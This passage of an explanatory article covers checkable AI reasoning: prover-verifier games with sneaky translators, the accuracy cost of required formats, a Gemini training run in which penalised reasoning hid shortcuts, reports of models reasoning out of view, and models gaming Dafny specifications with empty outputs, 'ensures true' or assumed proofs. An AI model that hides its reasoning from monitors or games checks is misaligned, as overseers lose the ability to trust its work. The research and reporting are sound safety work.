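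Here f is 1 if the translation is faithful and 0 otherwise. The sneaky translator receives the true answer so that it can avoid giving that answer without having to solve the problem. Kim and Lee proved a theorem like the original one, in which an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness, soundness and a faithful translator.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translations were right 56.9% of the time. The base model had scored 9.6%, and a prover that Kim and Lee trained with their own version of the original game scored 22.3%.

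The translator's match with the solver's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the translator was given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it. It gave that answer in 99.8% of the translations, and would have been just as accurate if the text above the answer had been meaningless. The result shows that this arrangement can preserve accuracy, but not that the translations are easy to check. Kim and Lee had no human judges to test that. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to deceive the verifier in the second round than in the first.

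The 22.3% figure probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable. The translator could read a full solution before it wrote anything, while the prover in the original game had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the gap. If it is, letting the prover reason first might recover much of the lost accuracy without a translator. Kim and Lee also changed several details of the original method and stopped training with it after four rounds, compared with eight for their own method.

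Both of their experiments used small, old models. The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, released in 2023, and the verifier was a version of Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. This gap looks much narrower than those that worked for Kirchner and colleagues, although theirs were measured in computing power rather than parameters.

Another difficulty is that the solver failed 43% of the test problems, and on those a faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the faithful and sneaky translators must then both get the verifier to accept something false.

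The training reward addresses this only in part. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average score loses points in proportion to its score, but one with a below-average score loses a flat 2 points. The scores are standardised across four attempts at each problem, so the proportional loss cannot exceed about 1.7. Even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer therefore loses less than an unconvincing one. A user would instead want a translation that makes the solver's mistake easy to see.

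### What a translated proof shows

In one of Kim and Lee's sample problems, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many they borrowed in total. The solver worked out that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator calculated the 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps but gave 126 as the answer. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the steps would prefer the sneaky version.

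It is only one example, and most readers could work out the missing sum. But the game allows such gaps because it defines both correctness and faithfulness by the final answer alone. A verifier that can do the last step itself need not mark down a solution that omits it.

If every step of a translated proof holds, the proof shows that the answer is right, however the solver found it, just as Cole's factors did. It doesn't show why the solver gave that answer or whether the solver would get a similar problem right.

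Some people read a model's reasoning to find out whether the model took a shortcut or had a hidden aim. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that these readers may want. Reasoning is verifiable if somebody else can reach the answer from it, and causally important if the model's own answer depended on it. A model can write reasoning that has only one of these properties. For example, a translation can be verifiable, but the solver's answer never depends on it because the solver finishes before the translator starts.

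Kirchner and colleagues regard this separation as a possible advantage. They worry that rewarding a model for how its working looks could limit its accuracy and encourage it to hide its intentions. With a translator, developers don't have to reward the solver in this way. Anyone investigating the solver's behaviour would have to read the original working, so a developer who supplies translations should keep the originals too.

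### Evidence from newer models

Researchers have since tested parts of the idea on newer models, though without a sneaky prover or human judges. In training a 7-billion-parameter model, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, cut off its reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and rewarded it if a smaller model could continue to the right answer. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on four maths benchmarks. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school problems, it rose from 89.4% to 92.0%.

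Yu and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy either. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of reasoning task, including geometry and matrix operations. To measure how verifiable its reasoning was, they deleted the final answer and asked a second model to work it out from the reasoning, once with the question and once without. If the reasoning is complete, including the question should make no difference. To measure the reasoning's causal importance, they cut it short at successive points and recorded how much the model's confidence in its answer changed.

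Training only for correct answers made the reasoning less verifiable on 17 of the 40 tasks and less causally important on 19. On 18 tasks, the model had in effect chosen its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Adding a reward for either property generally improved both and left accuracy about the same. The improvement remained in a stricter test that removed any paraphrase of the question, in case the second model had been using it to recover answers.

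In another experiment, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which the model's reasoning had been especially poor and showed it worked solutions from a stronger model before the main training. With enough of these examples, accuracy reached about 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without them, and the reasoning became much more verifiable. The examples may have taught the model how to solve the tasks as well as how to explain them, so the gain in accuracy may not be due to clearer writing.

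These experiments suggest that training a model to reason clearly does not have to make it less accurate, at least for small models. They do not measure how training against deception affects accuracy. Reasoning that helps a smaller model reach the right answer may still contain mistakes that the smaller model would miss. Kirchner and colleagues saw the helpful prover's accuracy fall at the end of each round, possibly because the same model was also learning the sneaky role of writing incorrect solutions. They did not test whether using separate models for the two roles would have prevented this.

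Among models not trained to be checkable, the more accurate ones tend to write reasoning that is less useful to weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models longer and longer portions of each piece and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for usefulness.

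The pattern has clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third for accuracy, at 70%, and first for usefulness. The models also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy causes poor legibility. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the trade-off is inevitable or exists only because developers have not trained for legibility.

The researchers also tested whether useful reasoning is easier to check. On competition maths, weak models checking for wrong solutions raised fewer false alarms when the reasoning came from models that ranked high for usefulness. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because checking a science answer often requires facts that the weak model doesn't know, and clear reasoning can't make up for that.

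### Problems without known answers

Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee, and the later training studies all used problems with known answers, but many of the questions people most want to check have no known answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that clear writing learned on maths might carry over to other subjects, but they trained on only one dataset and could not test this. They also suggest training signals that need no answer key, such as whether a model's solutions agree with each other.

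In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a prover only for high scores from the verifier, whether or not its answers were right. The prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and its accuracy fell below 20%. This generally took longer in later rounds of training, because the verifier had trained on the earlier failures, and with some verifiers it no longer happened within the 8,000 steps allowed. But the verifier could learn from those failures only because the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

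*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses existing models, without further training, as prover and verifier for expert questions on open-ended subjects. Neither model has access to the true answer during their exchange. The system then gives or withholds its answer based on the verifier's verdict. The paper makes no formal claim of soundness or completeness, so a user would have to rely on how often the verdicts had been right in tests.

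A firmer guarantee is possible if the verifier isn't a trained model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that prover-verifier games have mainly been used to train models, and contrasts them with the "self-proving models" that Noga Amit and colleagues developed. A self-proving model must convince a fixed, human-written verifier each time it answers, and the verifier must be sound against every possible prover. The model may fail to convince the verifier on some questions, but it cannot get a wrong answer accepted by learning the verifier's weaknesses. This approach works only for tasks where someone can specify exactly what the verifier should check.

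## What does a required format do to a model's reasoning?

Most developers who want machine-checkable output ask an already trained model to fill in a form. This can affect how well the model solves the problem. The format tax is a model's accuracy in free text minus its accuracy in the required format. Small models and older ones have often lost several percentage points, and sometimes far more, even though in theory a format only settles how to present an answer and the tax should be zero. Several newer commercial models lose little or nothing if the form is short. Most of the loss disappears when a model can reason in free text before filling in the form.

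Developers may then want to impose requirements on the reasoning as well. That is riskier, especially if they do it through training.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks the next token according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding first removes every token that would break the format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as follows:

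> p_GCD(x_t | x_<t, G) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · 1[x_t valid under G]

Here x_t is the next token, x_<t is everything written so far, and p is the model's own probability. G is the grammar, the exact rules of the format. The last factor is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. The sign ∝ means the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add up to 1.

Suppose the payment assistant has written `{"amount": ` and the schema requires a number next. The model gives "€" a probability of 60%, "1" 25%, "about" 10% and "9" 5%. The constraint removes "€" and "about", so "1" rises to 25/30, or 83%, and "9" to 17%. This does no harm, since the model would probably have written €1,280 anyway.

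But the method can distort an answer because it checks only the next token. Suppose the next field must be "approve" or "reject". Without the constraint, the model would write "reject" 40% of the time, "approve" 10% of the time, and "approve after checking the bank details" 50% of the time. Its first token is therefore "approve" in 60% of cases. The schema allows that token, so the program keeps it and then blocks everything except the closing quotation mark. The company receives an unconditional approval 60% of the time, although without the constraint the model would write "reject" four times as often as an unconditional approval.

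A family of methods called grammar-aligned decoding tries to correct this by applying the constraint to whole outputs:

> p_GAD(x) ∝ p(x) · 1[x ∈ L(G)]

Here x is a complete output and L(G) is the set of all outputs the grammar allows. In the example, the output would be "reject" 80% of the time and "approve" 20%. Computing these probabilities exactly is impractical for real outputs, so researchers use approximations. Even an exact method could not return the model's most probable answer, because that answer includes a condition and the schema doesn't allow one.

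### The first measurements

The dispute over the format tax began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks. The paper compared free text with three ways of getting a structured record, mostly in JSON, a common format that stores data as named fields with values. In the strictest, the provider's software forced the output to be valid JSON. In the second, the prompt described the format. In the loosest, the model answered in free text and then converted its answer.

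Stricter methods of enforcing a format generally gave worse results on reasoning tasks. In classification, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Flash got much better at choosing among 49 possible diseases when it had to answer in JSON, perhaps because the restriction ruled out some kinds of error.

Some of the largest losses had simple causes. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words. When forced to write JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time. Models generate text in order, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. Developers can avoid this by requiring the reasoning first, for example by placing the explanation before the decision in a payment record.

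Tam and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on grade-school maths was 87% when the prompt asked for JSON of any kind, and 23% when it specified a schema. They also recorded parsing errors in 60% of the model's JSON answers on that task, so unreadable output may explain much of the drop. Parsing errors can't explain every case, because Llama 3 8B had almost none on the last-letter task in JSON, yet its accuracy was 38 points lower than in free text.

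The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer, stricter schema feature. With the schema, the model scored 91.7% on grade-school maths, compared with 94.6% in free text, but it did slightly better with the schema on the last-letter task.

### The request costs more than the decoder

Many researchers blamed constrained decoding for the lost accuracy and worked on better decoding methods. Lee and colleagues tested whether constrained decoding was the cause. They gave ten models competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four were commercial. The researchers asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The formats were simple, with one part for the reasoning and one for the answer.

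For the open-weight models, 144 comparisons tested each format against free text on the three reasoning tasks, with and without constrained decoding. Accuracy was significantly lower with the format in 72 comparisons and significantly higher in 4. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant results. The losses were most consistent in maths, where 40 of 48 comparisons were significantly worse, and least consistent in science, where 6 of 48 were. The science test had only 198 questions, which makes small losses harder to detect.

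To find the cause, the researchers kept the request for a format the same and switched constrained decoding on and off in 72 combinations of model, task and format. They found a significant effect in 39 combinations. In 36 of these, the effect appeared with the request alone, and in the other 3 it appeared only when the decoder enforced the format. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6.

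Across all the prompts tested, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% in the required format without constrained decoding, and 55.7% with it. Grammar-aligned decoding could therefore recover only a small part of the lost accuracy.

Asking a model for a record may lead it to leave out working that it needs. Formatted responses were shorter than free-text responses to the same question 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Lee and colleagues found that a right answer was most likely to become wrong when the format made the response much shorter or much longer.

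Part of the apparent loss came from the scoring. The researchers' first scoring program often failed to recognise correct maths answers inside markup, or marked "10%" wrong because the answer key listed 10. When they replaced the program with a language model as judge, the average loss in maths fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so faulty scoring had accounted for about a third of it.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average when they were asked for a format, without constrained decoding, than when they answered in free text. For Grok and GPT-5.4 nano, much of the gain came from the logic puzzles, where a template may have helped them work through the clues in order. The older GPT-5 nano scored 5.2 points lower with a format.

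Constrained decoding also did not clearly harm the three newer models when they wrote JSON. But when the decoder forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and skipped the calculation. The output was valid XML, so a format check would have accepted it. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON. GPT-5 nano, the previous version, scored 87% on the same prompt, so upgrading to a newer model can introduce this kind of problem.

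### Longer forms and harder problems

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested a much longer schema, of 1,774 characters, on 100 of the hardest problems in a competition maths collection. Before giving a final answer, the model had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, give a result and a check for every step, and suggest another way to verify the answer.

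Long instructions might lower accuracy whatever the format, so Fan added a control condition in which the model received similar instructions but could answer in ordinary prose. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Short request, free text | Long instructions, prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
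| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The long instructions lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and having to answer in JSON lowered it by another 28. On easy grade-school problems, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. Fan concludes that the loss depends on how much spare capacity a model has. A model with plenty can keep track of brackets and fields while it does the maths, but a model near its limit does the maths less well.

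Shorter schemas lowered scores much less. In a separate set of runs, Haiku scored 90.3% with a schema that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, 86.0% with one that required an approach and a list of steps, and 55.3% with the full schema.

A schema can also leave too little room for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with only an answer field and 58.7% when it also had a field for reasoning. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It shows that if a model may produce only a finite set of outputs and cannot write out its reasoning, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is. Writing out intermediate results lets a model take more steps.

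The result for Sonnet is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original runs, while its scores in the other conditions hadn't changed. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider was running the model. That may be right, but a change that affects only the long schema is hard to distinguish from a loss caused by the format itself, and a customer would have lost the same accuracy either way.

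Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students. Accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be chance (p = 0.09). On graduate-level science questions Opus lost 4.0 points, which could also be chance. The two results together are statistically significant, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory. On 500 much harder maths questions, of which Opus solved only 29%, the format made almost no difference. The strongest models of early 2026 may therefore have lost a little accuracy on some hard problems when answering in JSON, but the evidence is weak.

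### Why the two papers disagree about Haiku

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained slightly from a required format in Lee and colleagues' tests and lost 36 points in Fan's. Most of the difference comes from a limit on response length. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and with the long schema Haiku reached that limit on 49 of the 100 problems and got 45 of them wrong. The final answer was the last field in the schema, so a response that ran out of tokens might never reach it. When that happened, the scoring program took the last number in the text as the answer.

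Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens. When Fan did the same, Haiku's accuracy with the long schema rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its score in free text. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the schema, since Haiku lost no accuracy in Fan's tests with a two-field schema like the ones Lee and colleagues used.

The difficulty of the problems explains less. Fan used only problems from the hardest level, but Haiku's free-text accuracy on them was 88.7%, close to its 91.8% on Lee and colleagues' maths problems. Haiku solved only 60.1% of Lee and colleagues' science questions, and a required format didn't lower its accuracy on those either.

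The GPT-4o-mini results are better evidence for Fan's theory. The model never reached the token limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%, so something other than a lack of tokens was making it worse at maths.

### How common the loss is

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating the effect of one factor from others that vary with it. According to Fan, they found that the output format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, which fits Fan's own results on easy problems. This doesn't rule out a large loss in the other five scenarios or with a long schema, so developers still need to test their own schema on their own task.

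All of these studies predate the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026. The trend from 2024 to early 2026 suggests that the newest models would lose little accuracy with a short JSON schema, but GPT-5.4 nano's trouble with XML is a reason to test each new model and format.

A required format can also make answers less varied, which accuracy tests don't measure. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree". In prose, 94% of the answers to that prompt were "oak". Across the prompts, requiring a format lowered the average rarity of answers from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, where a higher number means a rarer answer. "Collapses" is a strong word, since only six of the 44 models changed clearly individually. But all six moved towards the most common answer, and the model that had given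 the most unusual answers lost 1.31 bits. Less variety makes no difference when the answer is the amount on an invoice, but it could matter to an accountant who asks for possible explanations of a missing delivery and gets the same obvious one every time.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If a model loses accuracy because it has to reason and fill in a form at the same time, the obvious remedy is to separate the two tasks. Kim and Lee's solver and translator divide the work similarly, but this remedy needs no training.

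Lee and colleagues separated answering from formatting by using two calls to the same model. In the first, they asked for an answer in free text without mentioning a format. In the second, they asked the model to convert that answer into the required format. Compared with writing the formatted answer directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons, by an average of 6.8 points, and reduced it in 2. The two-call method used roughly twice as many tokens.

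The researchers also let the model think in a scratchpad before writing the formatted answer. This improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points, but reduced it in 11. On the writing tasks, the scratchpad didn't remove the loss, but using two calls removed much of it. For example, a request for LaTeX lowered the quality score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, by 6.8 points, but by only 0.5 with two calls.

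When a second call copied the model's free-text answer into the required format, average accuracy was higher than in free text for 15 of the 18 pairs of model and task. Copying an answer shouldn't improve it, so the second call may have changed some of the answers, or the scoring program may have read the formatted ones more reliably. Anyone who keeps the free-text reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer should check that the formatted answer matches the free-text one.

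Fan used a single prompt that told the model to solve the problem first and then write up the solution in JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. The method recovered 80% of Haiku's loss relative to free text and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of reasoning before formatting, because the two-stage prompt also had a much shorter schema. In the experiment on schema length, Haiku scored 86.0% with a schema of about that size while reasoning and formatting at the same time, so the shorter schema could explain its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% in that experiment, so it probably did benefit from reasoning first.

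The largest loss came from function calling, an interface that developers often use for agents. It lets a model send its output directly to a software tool. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to call the tool immediately, the model wrote no reasoning and solved 10% of the problems. It solved 59%, about the same as in free text, when it could reason in one turn and call the tool in the next.

These findings concern formats that affect only how an answer looks. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to program code or function calls, where a constraint can also rule out wrong answers. They cite an experiment by Raspanti and colleagues (2025) in which constrained decoding made models better at translating sentences into formal logic. A malformed formula is a wrong answer in that task, so the constraint prevents mistakes.

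### Should the reasoning have a required form too?

When a model reasons in free text and then fills in a record, a program can check the record but little of the reasoning. A developer might therefore want the reasoning in fixed steps too, so that a program can test each one.

Fan's long schema did roughly this. It required each step's expression, inputs and result, which a program could usefully check by redoing the arithmetic. It also required a difficulty estimate and a list of common mistakes, but a program could only confirm that the model had filled these in. Those fields used tokens and may have reduced accuracy without making the answer easier to check.

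A developer who wants checkable steps can let the model reason freely, then ask for the steps in the final record. Like Kim and Lee's translations, those steps may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer.

Asking a model for a format affects only that response. Rewarding or penalising its written reasoning during training has a lasting effect on what it writes, including in situations the developer never considered. The main objection to such training is that written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to check another's reasoning during programming tasks for reward hacking, which is specification gaming aimed at the score a model receives in training. Reading the reasoning could reveal far more reward hacking than watching only the model's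 actions and outputs, even when the reader was the weaker model. The researchers also warned that penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals could teach it to hide its intentions.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They recommended that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions affect it.

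### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026 Google published a measurement of the effect that penalizing a model's written reasoning can have. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

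During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features suggesting a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. Even so, at the end of the first run the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Google cites the result to illustrate why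 it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Rewarding a model's reasoning may not always encourage concealment. Yu and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that another model could follow to the answer, and the first model's reasoning became more complete with no clear loss of accuracy. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts is different because a model can avoid it by using shortcuts without mentioning them. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether their model hid anything.

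A required format could make a model's stated reasoning more accurate or more misleading, depending on what the checker tests. If the checker recomputes the arithmetic in every step, the model has to get the arithmetic right. If it only confirms that every step has a justification, training will favour justifications that look acceptable, even for steps the model took for some other reason. A developer can avoid this pressure by using the checker only to flag problems and keeping its verdicts out of the training reward.

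### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Rules about written reasoning also depend on models continuing to reason in writing. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's model Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with Korbak, and Constantin points out that the paper had asked developers to report such changes.

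Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it may be able to control what the text shows. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was especially good at this, and that nobody knew about the ability when Google released the model because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

Another reason stronger models lose less accuracy to a required format may be that they can solve problems without writing much down. On the hard maths problems that both Sonnet and Haiku solved in free text, Fan found that Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. A model that needs only 94 tokens has plenty of room left for a long form. It also gives anyone checking its reasoning much less to read.

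## Can an output pass the check and still be wrong?

A wrong output can pass a check for three reasons. The specification may be so weak that a useless answer satisfies it. The output may contain every required part, but some of those parts may have no meaningful content. Or the checker may have a fault and accept something its own rules forbid. In experiments with AI-written code, weak specifications have been the main problem. Faults in checkers are rarer, but in 2026 people using AI found a series of them.

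### A sorting program that returns nothing

A checker that tests only whether a sorted list is in ascending order will accept an empty list, whatever numbers the program was given. Here is a Dafny program that exploits this. The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
    ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
    r := [];
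}
```

The specification requires each number in the result to be no greater than any number after it. An empty list has no pair of numbers that could break this rule, so a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification for every input.

Requiring the result to be as long as the input would exclude the empty list, but a program could then return a row of zeros. Requiring both lists to contain the same values would exclude the zeros, but a program could still drop one copy of a number and repeat another. The condition that closes the gap is `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)`, which means that every number occurs equally often in both lists. For the input 2, 1, 2, each added condition has this effect:

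| Result | In order | Same length too | Same values too | Same counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 0, 0, 0 | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| 1, 1, 2 | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| 1, 2, 2 | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Only one list is in order and has the right counts, so any result that meets both conditions is correct. But the specification doesn't limit how long the program may take. If the program sorted invoices by amount, two invoices for €1,280 could also come out in either order.

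People easily leave gaps like these because they write specifications with a sensible program in mind, and no sensible sorting program returns an empty list. But a model trained to pass the check may return one, because its training rewards any output that passes.

### Training against weak specifications

In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems in Dafny, using Dafny's verdicts as the reward. On problems kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so these percentages are not the share of programs that passed.

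Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out problems. In one, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be zero or more. The model's whole program was `result := 0`, which Dafny correctly accepted. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification used a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model simply called that function.

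The farm program returns the right area, so a user would have no complaint, but it is a problem for training because the model earned full reward without working anything out. The cowbell program would be useless to anyone. Five problems are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from such shortcuts, but the model's programs also became short and repetitive during training, which is a common symptom of weak specifications.

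To remove the bad problems, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the problem's description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Tan kept 1,149 of them. When Tan repeated the training on these tasks, the average held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The new set drew on more sources and excluded trivial tasks, so its tasks were probably harder as well as better specified, and the drop from 58.1% doesn't measure gaming alone.

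In Tan's last run, a model with 30 billion parameters had four attempts at each problem and received Dafny's error messages between attempts. It solved 5.4% of the held-out problems before training and 31.1% after. The thesis's abstract reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the smaller model's final reward with a single attempt, so that comparison overstates what the feedback contributed.

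### Stopping a model from changing the question

The filtered tasks came from the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues, who checked their own results for cheating. Some models inserted a command that makes the checker assume what they were supposed to prove. Others replaced the specification with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. The researchers blocked both by rejecting such commands and preventing models from editing the specification. Models also copied solutions that appeared in the specification, as in the farm problem. The researchers partly prevented this by marking helper functions as usable only in specifications, so the finished program couldn't call them. They had also expected models to hide a specification by putting comment markers before and after it, but no model did.

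They then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source, and found no cheating that their checks had missed. But about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language or a description. Roughly a quarter of the inspected successes therefore solved a different problem from the one intended.

Ma and colleagues built an audit into the reward itself. For every program a model submits, the audit extracts the specification and compares it with the original, so it catches any clause that the model has weakened, dropped or added. It also searches for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof. The audit overrides the verifier, as the scores show:

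| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Proves everything, with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Proves part of it honestly | 0 to 1 |
| Passes the verifier by altering the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should have proved | −2 or less |

Under this scheme, an honest failure always earns at least as much as a dishonest pass. Ma and colleagues' strong results on held-out programs show that a model can learn well under such an audit, but not how often the model would have cheated without one.

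A locked specification and an audit take little effort, and there is little reason to train or test a model without them. But they protect only the specification the model was given. The cowbell program would have passed any such audit, because the model didn't change the specification.

### Testing the specification with wrong answers

One way to find a weak specification is to test whether it rejects answers known to be wrong. For sorting, three wrong answers to the list 2, 1, 2 were enough to expose each gap in turn.

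*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this test and uses it to train models that write specifications for existing programs. Its example is a program that finds the largest number in a list, returning 5 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and −1 for an empty list. The system runs the program to get these results. A language model then proposes 14, 100 and 3 as wrong results for the first list and 99 for the empty one.

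Suppose the specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. Of the four wrong answers, it rejects the answer 3 but accepts 14, 100, and 99 for the empty list, so it scores 1 out of 4. If it also requires the result to be a number from the list, it rejects 14 and 100 too and scores 3 out of 4. To reject 99, it has to define the result for an empty list.

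The program satisfies all of these specifications, so Dafny would accept every one, and a reward based only on its verdict would be the same for all of them. Huang and colleagues based the reward for specifications that passed Dafny on the share of wrong answers they rejected. On a benchmark unlike the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a Dafny pass rate 50% higher in relative terms than one trained only to imitate examples, and its score for rejecting wrong answers was 26% higher, also in relative terms.

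The test depends on a person or a model coming up with wrong answers that expose the specification's gaps. Huang and colleagues use a language model to look for gaps that the existing wrong answers miss, but it may overlook some too. The method also assumes that the program's own results are correct. If the program mistakenly returned −1 for lists of one number, the best-scoring specification would describe that mistake exactly. The method works only for specifications that a computer can evaluate on a particular input and output, which rules out some conditions that cover infinitely many values.

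Bursuc and colleagues suggest a complementary test for the finished program. Some of their Lean tasks come with ordinary unit tests, which they hide from the model because it could easily write a program that passes tests it can see. One hidden test with the right number of cowbells would catch the program that always returns 0.

### Required fields with nothing in them

A check may require a field without testing its contents. A company that uses an AI assistant to pay its invoices might require a reason for each approval, and the assistant might write "This payment is appropriate" every time. GPT-5.4 nano similarly filled a required answer field with placeholders. A required citation can also point to a real source that doesn't support the claim.

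Formal proofs have fields of this kind too, but they are harder to fake. The program that sums an array needed the invariant i ≥ 0. Suppose its author offers the invariant "true" instead, which holds whatever the program does. The verification condition then becomes:

> For every i, if i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.

This is false when i is −1, so the checker rejects the proof. The empty invariant fails because the rest of the proof depends on information from the real invariant.

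The problem returns if each part of a proof is scored separately. The statement "true" holds before the loop and after every pass, so a simple count of proved statements would include it, and a model could raise its score by adding more statements like it. Ma and colleagues prevent this by fixing, before the model starts, the number and type of conditions to be proved.

For tasks in which the model had to supply only the missing invariants and other annotations, they also tested whether its annotations were strong enough to imply the hidden ones from an existing proof. They discarded any hidden statement that Dafny could prove without the model's help. This is a good test of content, but it needs a finished proof to compare with, which a new program won't have.

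Awarding partial credit for form carries the same risk. Tan's first training run gave some reward to programs that merely compiled, and the model increasingly produced standard templates that compiled even when they failed verification.

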